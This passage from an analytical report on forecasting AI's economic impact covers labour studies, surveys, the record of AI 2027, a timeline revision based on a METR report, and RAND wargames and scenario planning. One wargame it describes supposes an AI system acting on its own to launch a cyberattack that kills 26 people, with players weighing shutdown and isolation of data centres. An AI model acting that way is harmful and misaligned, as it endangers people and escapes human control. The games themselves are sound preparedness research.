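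The résumé study and the Danish study differ on whether firms that adopt AI are responsible for the decline. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that junior employment at the US adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters. The studies define adoption differently. Most Danish employers in exposed occupations had taken some step to promote chatbots, whereas a firm that recruits AI integrators has probably begun to rebuild its work around AI. Both results could be right if only deeper adoption reduces junior hiring. But firms that recruit AI integrators may also be reorganising for other reasons, and the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

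Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work. In the ADP payroll data, the gap remains after Brynjolfsson and his co-authors control for remote work and interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the gap also appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

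The payroll and wage studies also differ on how employers adjust. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer young people in work but little change in base pay, while Azar and colleagues find lower pay and no change in employment. In the 2030 model, the first pattern resembles rigid wages and the second flexible ones. An author who tracked only pay or only employment could therefore miss the effect.

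### What the public and experts expect

When Korinek and colleagues ran the answers from their August 2026 survey of US adults through the model, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. The individual answers don't match that scenario nearly as well:

| Assumption for 2030 | Median answer | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 44% | 30% |
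| Diffusion | 40% | 40% |
| Automation share | 47% | 75% |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Respondents expect more capable AI than the substantial scenario assumes, but they expect it to replace workers less often, and these differences partly offset each other. Opinions vary widely. About 30 percent of respondents think AI will save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent think it will at least halve the time. The middle half of the GDP results ranges from 3 to 19 percent.

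Some of the agreement is built in, because Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover, including how many new tasks appear and how easily the economy adds capital. The results also come from only the 3,259 of 10,980 respondents who answered all five questions.

People give much lower figures when asked about growth directly. The median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey by Karger and colleagues was 2.5 percent a year. The answers that Korinek and colleagues collected imply 5.3 percent in the year to January 2030, but that figure comes from the model's equations as well as from people's beliefs about AI. Economists in the institute's survey expected 3.5 percent even under rapid AI progress, which is below the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent in 2030.

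Agreement among respondents can't validate a model, because even wide agreement on how many firms will use AI isn't evidence about how wages respond. Respondents may also agree because they have read the same news. A better test is a backtest, in which economists run the model on a past period and compare the results with what happened. But before mid-2026 the three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP, so even a perfect match would not show which one is right.

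Repeated surveys are more useful than one-off surveys because they give experts a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, collects experts' forecasts of AI's capabilities, adoption and impact over time. If its members predict adoption well over several years, their forecasts for the following year will deserve more weight.

### The record of *AI 2027*

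The predictions in *AI 2027* varied widely in accuracy, which the overall grade from Lifland and Kokotajlo does not show. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 percent, an increase of less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

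The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category puts progress at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. Treating the 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they were grading their own predictions and admit that at least one was easy. *AI 2027* overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which matters for any scenario about who controls AI. It put the lead at three to nine months, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the real lead among US companies was two months at most.

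Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88 percent on the same software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Sales grew faster than expected even though test scores rose more slowly, so benchmarks may be a poor guide to economic use.

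### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions. It lengthened its timelines during 2025, but by its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little further change in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

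Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. On that guess, AI's help alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

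In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this as a failure of their model. But one of their new forecasts reuses the model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's figure. Its median date for the arrival of the AI researcher is February 2027. Relying on these few simulations is risky because they may match the figure for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

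METR's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from a speed-up of 1.1 times to 2.9 times depending on how hard the tests are assumed to be. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only about 8 percent. The public version of the report omits the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other prominent people who revised their forecasts after the same report, as well as many sceptics. Those revisions all rely on METR's report, so they aren't independent confirmation.

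Faster AI research makes the extreme scenario's assumptions about what AI can do more plausible, but it doesn't show that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI faster. Rapid research progress with little change in the labour market is consistent with both the early part of the extreme scenario and a world where highly capable AI goes largely unused. The spread of AI use through the economy is therefore the most important thing to measure next.

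### What can go wrong with indicators

In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues criticise the evidence behind AGI forecasts, and most of their criticisms also apply to economic indicators. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI until it arrives, and a good record on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts did no better than non-experts, and they rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least robust signals, well below trends in computing power and investment.

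Benchmarks also stop being useful quickly. Scores on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. After that, the test could barely distinguish between leading models. Models may also have seen test questions in training. Reported scores go out of date quickly too, even within the RAND report. Its list of indicators describes models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but an earlier chapter reports a score of roughly 85 percent.

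Forecasters also depend on AI companies for data. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems before announcing its own model's results. Sarma and colleagues note that the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research belong to the AI laboratories. The usage records behind the 14 percent figure for tasks affected also belong to them. A scenario's author should look for at least one indicator from a source that has nothing to gain from the result.

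Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips that became a target for the whole industry. Forecasts about AI could affect the labour-market data in a similar way. If managers read that AI will soon do junior work, they may stop hiring juniors before AI can do that work. The decline would then appear at firms that hardly use AI as well as at firms that do use it. This would fit the Danish results, though nobody has shown that it explains them.

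### When to reassess

Sarma and colleagues propose that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers concern capability. The economic indicators in their report, such as productivity and the depth of adoption, have no numerical thresholds. Planners could add thresholds for growth in AI's share of work or for a fall in the labour share.

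A threshold works better as a commitment to re-examine the evidence by a certain date than as an automatic trigger for a policy. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires", because governments have not changed course as AI passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

The right evidence also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before companies release it, while help for workers can wait for visible changes in jobs, pay or productivity. But governments need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of work roughly quadruples between January 2028 and January 2030, so a government that waited for conclusive labour data before starting would probably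 finish too late.

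## Playing scenarios out with people, and whether scenario planning helps

A government can use a tabletop game to rehearse a scenario before any data arrive. Players take the roles of officials or company leaders, hear about an invented crisis and decide what to do with little time and incomplete information. In the 2030 model's extreme scenario, compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Playing out that scenario might reveal that none of the players knows who has the authority to pay the workers.

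### How a game tests a scenario

Suppose five players represent the US Treasury, the Labor Department, a state governor, an AI company and a union. The facilitator tells them that a tenth of office workers have lost their jobs within a year and that several states' unemployment funds are nearly empty. The governor wants to keep paying people whose benefits are about to run out, but needs federal money. The Treasury player proposes a tax on AI companies, which would require an act of Congress. The union wants payments only for people who lost work to AI, but the Labor Department has no way to identify them. After an hour the group has probably not solved the problem, but has found two gaps that a government could start to fill now.

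RAND has built a series of such games called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, without preparation, and face a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. An expert briefs them, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what to do. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse. Players then look back at their first decisions, and in some games they also discuss what anyone could have done beforehand. RAND analysts later search the notes for the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had and the ready-made plans ("playbooks") that somebody should have written.

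In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players advise the US president after a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first turn nobody knows who did it. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas an attack by an AI system acting on its own would require rapid cooperation with China. They couldn't prepare for both at once, so they wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. They considered shutting down vulnerable machines, but didn't know which ones or whether the government could do it.

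These results are useful even if no such attack ever happens. A plan that depends on shutting down certain machines needs a list of them, and officials can check today whether that list exists.

### RAND's games about economic disruption

The games most relevant to wages and institutions are the 26 that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. They used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and the other about business and civil society. In *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), Sytsma and three co-authors report that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. They conclude more broadly that economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has.

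The report also describes the capabilities, playbooks and other preparations that players thought would be needed if economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control might all break down in the same period. The long-run models leave out this combination. If people stopped accepting the state's decisions just as it needed new taxes to pay displaced workers, the state might be unable to make those payments even if a model showed they were affordable.

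The warning about safety nets fits the history of displaced workers and the size of the transfers in the 2030 model, but it is weak additional evidence. RAND designed these games to explore economic disruption caused by AI, so players were almost certain to discuss lost jobs. The gaps players identified after accepting the premise are more informative, because they are less likely to have come from the script.

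Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, combine observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the leading AI research and technical progress outpaces regulation. Business and civil society could fill some of the gaps. For example, an employer can choose to replace its staff slowly without waiting for a new law, though it may lose sales to firms that move faster.

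RAND has run many more games than these. Girven, one of the researchers behind the platform, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the games averaged about 13 or 14 players. If the 26 economic and civil society games were about as large, they had roughly 350 player places in total, though some people may have played more than once. A more recent RAND page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the total at hundreds of simulations.

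### A race between players

In *Intelligence Rising*, an older game, teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

| | RAND's Infinite Potential | *Intelligence Rising* |
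|---|---|---|
| Main question | What would decision-makers need in this crisis? | How might a race to advanced AI unfold? |
| Players | One group of 10 to 16 | Four or more governments and companies |
| Average length | 2 hours | About 4.5 hours |
| What drives events | Mostly the script | The players' moves, within the game's rules |
| Who identifies the patterns | RAND analysts, from notes | Three lead facilitators, in structured interviews |

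Competition lets players create problems for one another that the designers didn't script. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, and that espionage was widespread. Players usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, and deception was common even after they agreed to slow down. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. When a race ended with national blocs facing each other, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

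In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. The real gap between leading US companies is also small, at most two months by Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate. A post-AGI scenario that begins with one company owning all the advanced AI therefore needs an explanation of how that company stayed ahead.

The game mostly covers the period before a post-AGI scenario begins, so its results are much more relevant to the starting conditions, such as who controls AI and whether governments trust one another, than to wages. RAND's games also stop early, and players assume that politics, technology and international relations are like today's unless the script says otherwise. That makes the crisis easier to understand, but the players can't show how institutions would work after decades of AGI.

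### Why repeated results can mislead

If players make the same choice in 40 games, that is weaker evidence than an effect that appears in 40 experiments, because the same designers chose the crisis that every group receives. In RAND's games, players also receive possible courses of action, which make some responses easier to think of than others. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes sense for drawing out ideas but makes the runs harder to compare.

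*Intelligence Rising* has a more specific version of this problem. One of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Its rules lead players towards radically transformative AI, so a facilitator can't use the game to show that AI will be transformative, or even that people will race to build it. Whether players keep the agreements they sign is better evidence, since the rules presumably allow them to.

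The players aren't a sample of decision-makers either. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and only seven were current or former senior government officials. The fourth run had 11 current or former officials and no analysts, so averaging it with the others would hide any difference between how officials and researchers behave. The same caution applies to the economic games, where a union leader and a bank executive might see different dangers in the same layoffs.

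Even experienced players make decisions that reflect what they already believe. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), Predd, Chessen and Smith report on six games in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and a US company then says it has already reached it. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about AI's dangers were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. These decisions show what the players believe, but can't settle which belief is correct.

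Role-playing also has limits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing one party's president to playing the other's. No player will lose an election or a job over a bad decision, and someone playing a governor in a two-hour game doesn't get calls from donors or angry voters.

Games also affect the people who run them. After four years, the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* were much more worried about a military conflict over AI and more accepting of China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may have learned something about how races unfold, but the games gave them no information about Chinese leaders' intentions. Spending 200 hours watching imaginary wars over AI might also make a real one seem more likely.

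Designers could test how far the script determines the result by randomly assigning groups to different versions of it. Suppose RAND ran 13 games in which half of office jobs disappear in a year and 13 in which the same jobs disappear over ten years. If nearly every group still called for a new safety net, the recommendation wouldn't depend on the speed of the shock. Designers could also ask each player to write down a recommendation privately before the discussion, to see how many people the group persuaded. Without such comparisons, games are better for finding questions than for answering them. Practitioners describe a similar purpose in CNA's *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About* (2025), which mentions uncovering unknowns and new lines of inquiry.

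### Lawson's criticism of "day after" exercises

In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, and were "racing to educate members of Congress". In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) says cybersecurity companies and officials have told the same story for thirty years. In that story, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only a disaster, or the fear of one, will make Washington act. News outlets then treat the exercise as evidence of the threat because serious people seem worried. Lawson thinks companies use such scenarios much like marketing, to get a policy they would benefit from.

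The method is named after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND developed the method and, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*, used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks. Lawson points to a 1996 RAND study in which Iran carries out devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the US. Writing while the US was at war with Iran, he judged cyberattacks to be the least effective of Iran's responses up to that point.

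This comparison doesn't refute the 1996 study, since RAND wrote the scenario to explore a problem and not to predict a war. It may even have helped the US improve its defences, although Lawson gives no evidence either way. His stronger point is that if members of Congress hear only about the worst case, they may fund protection against it and neglect more likely ones, whatever the scenario's designers intended.

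His criticism applies less directly to RAND's current games than to the companies' private ones, because RAND is a non-profit organisation and publishes its results. But several donors behind the Robot Insurgency work, such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, are known for their concern about catastrophic AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but they can still affect which crises researchers have money to study. If there are many games about rogue AI and few about slow, uneven adoption, that doesn't mean rogue AI is more likely.

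Lawson's point about panic is also relevant to the games. In two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players discussed the public's reaction, and in the first turn they concentrated on preventing panic. No player represented the public. A game about mass unemployment would have the same gap if displaced workers appeared only as a problem for officials to manage.

Lawson agrees that planning for uncertain events is worthwhile and notes that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic. The remaining question is whether people make better decisions after working through scenarios.

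### Shell and the oil shock

The usual success story is Royal Dutch Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil crisis. Pierre Wack, who led the company's scenario work, told it in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. His team had argued that oil-producing countries would soon have good reason to limit output, because some already earned more than they could usefully spend. Its 1972 scenarios showed managers that business as usual could continue only with several near-miracles. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the standard conclusion that scenarios helped Shell handle the shock much better than its competitors.

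There are good reasons to doubt that the scenarios made so much difference. The best-known account comes from the person who led the work, and Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, disputed parts of the usual history in a 2012 article. Others also saw trouble coming. In April 1973 James Akins, an American diplomat, published a warning in *Foreign Affairs* subtitled "This Time the Wolf Is Here". Shell also made other mistakes despite its planning. That same year it agreed to buy half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business, and it lost a great deal of money on the investment.

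Nobody knows how Shell would have done without scenarios. It differed from its competitors in many ways, including where it got its oil and how much freedom it gave local managers. A single successful company can show that scenario planning is compatible with good decisions, but estimating its effect would require comparing many firms that use it with many similar firms that don't.

### Experiments on judgment

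Experiments can provide that comparison, but so far they have mostly measured what people believe, not how their organisations perform. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked business students for ranges they were confident would contain an uncertain quantity, and had them work with scenarios. Their ranges became about 50% wider. He saw this as an improvement because people are usually overconfident, and their ranges miss the truth far more often than they expect.

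How much it helps to widen a range depends on how much too narrow it was. Suppose someone's 90 percent ranges contain the true value only half the time, and their errors follow a normal distribution. Making the ranges 50 percent wider would raise the success rate to about 69 percent, still well short of 90. The ranges would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to reach 90 percent. Someone who was already well calibrated would do worse with wider ranges.

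Imagining scenarios in detail can make people's probability estimates inconsistent, as Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked people, including experts, about the futures of Canada and Japan, and had them break broad outcomes down into more specific scenarios. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. For example, someone might first give a 30 percent chance that a country breaks up. After thinking through four ways it could happen, they might give these 20, 15, 15 and 10 percent, which makes 60, while still giving a 70 percent chance that the country stays together. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many ideas than among those who relied on one big idea, although the first group were generally better forecasters.

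Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results are compatible. A detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely, which helps a person who had ignored that outcome but can mislead one who had already given it a sensible probability. An author who wants probabilities for post-AGI scenarios should therefore ask for them both before and after people read the stories, and check that each set adds up to no more than one.

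Students in a classroom may also react differently from professionals with a decision to make. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with experts in freight transport, who judged long-term infrastructure investments before and after working with scenarios. They didn't find that using several scenarios consistently made the experts less confident. The experts rated an investment higher after a scenario in which it would be useful and lower after one in which it wouldn't. Those who had considered several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible investments.

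This is the best evidence of the three for how planners might use post-AGI scenarios, but it also shows a risk. If even one scenario can change an expert's view of an investment, whoever chooses the scenario has some control over the recommendation. Reading several scenarios that favour different choices gives some protection against this. The preference for flexibility seems reasonable when nobody knows what will happen, but flexibility costs money, and the experiments couldn't show whether the flexible investments would pay off decades later.

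Scenario planning may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded in another way. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found this effect experimentally in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). This is useful in a policy debate where "AI replaces half of office work" and "AI frees half of office workers' time" could describe the same facts. The finding does not show whether an organisation that plans with scenarios does better over ten years than a similar one that spends the money on something else.

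### Comparing old scenarios with what happened

Older scenarios can now be compared with events. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. In several of its scenarios, growth continues for decades and then collapses. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with data on ten variables. The closest matches were a scenario with twice the original resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. The worst match was the scenario in which society deliberately stabilises itself.

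This match provides little evidence about the collapse, although news reports treated it as support. Herrington herself pointed out that the scenarios follow similar paths until about 2020 and separate afterwards. Most of the data come from years when almost any scenario with continued growth would have fitted. The three scenarios for 2030 have the same problem, since they hardly differ before 2027. Economists such as William Nordhaus had long objected that the model gave too little weight to prices and technological progress, which can lead people to use less of a scarce resource or find a substitute. A good match during the period of growth doesn't answer that objection, because the objection concerns what happens when resources run short.

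The UN climate panel's emissions scenarios from 2000 would have failed an assessment after five years but passed one after twenty. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that carbon dioxide emissions had grown by more than 3 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than in even the most fossil-fuel-intensive scenarios. Much of the increase came from China, where coal use was rising quickly. Growth then slowed to about 1 percent a year in the 2010s, and when Jiesper Pedersen and colleagues compared several generations of scenarios with the longer record, they found that global emissions had stayed within the scenarios' ranges.

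With later climate scenarios, many readers took a very high scenario, rather than a middle one, as the forecast. This pathway, known as RCP8.5, became especially common in research. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in 2020 that many people presented it as "business as usual", although its creators had meant it as an unusually high case and it required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Matthew Burgess and colleagues (2021) also found that the panel's more recent baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, had overestimated economic growth and emissions.

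### What would be a fair test?

It is fairer to judge a set of scenarios by whether it covered what happened than to fail each scenario that didn't happen, since at most one can match events closely. But an author can always achieve coverage by making the range wide enough. For example, a claim that the labour share in 2050 will be between zero and 100 percent can't be wrong, but it is useless. A fair test therefore also compares the width of the range with that of a simple alternative, such as continuing past trends with a margin based on past errors.

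A set of scenarios can also cover a wide range for each variable but miss plausible combinations of them. In the 2030 scenarios, the GDP gain ranges from 1.6 to 32.4 percent and the labour share from about 60 percent down to 45. Suppose GDP ends up 25 percent higher and the labour share is 59 percent. Both are within range, but no scenario combines such a large gain with such a high labour share. Someone who planned for the extreme scenario would have prepared for mass unemployment, while the modest one would have led them to expect much less growth.

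To count the surprises that a set of scenarios missed, someone who hasn't read the set should list the developments that mattered most, and someone else should check which of them appear in any scenario. Scenario writers who do this themselves will tend to remember their successes. For energy scenarios from 2000, the list would probably include China's coal boom and the later collapse in solar panel prices. These pushed emissions in opposite directions, so a set could get total emissions roughly right while missing both.

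It is harder to find out whether a scenario changed any choices, although Wack used that standard. He thought scenarios had failed if managers still saw the world in the same way. To test this, researchers could ask 40 state labour agencies for their plans for a rapid rise in unemployment, give scenarios to 20 chosen at random, and ask all 40 again a year later. They should count changes in budgets, staff or rules, because officials who enjoyed a workshop may say it changed their thinking even if they do nothing differently.

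A scenario exercise may change a plan for the worse. Nobody can wait for AGI to find out whether it has, but smaller shocks happen often and can be used as tests. If agencies in the scenario group paid benefits faster after the next large regional layoff, and their emergency systems didn't break down, that would be evidence that the exercise had improved their preparation, at least for crises like the one they had practised.
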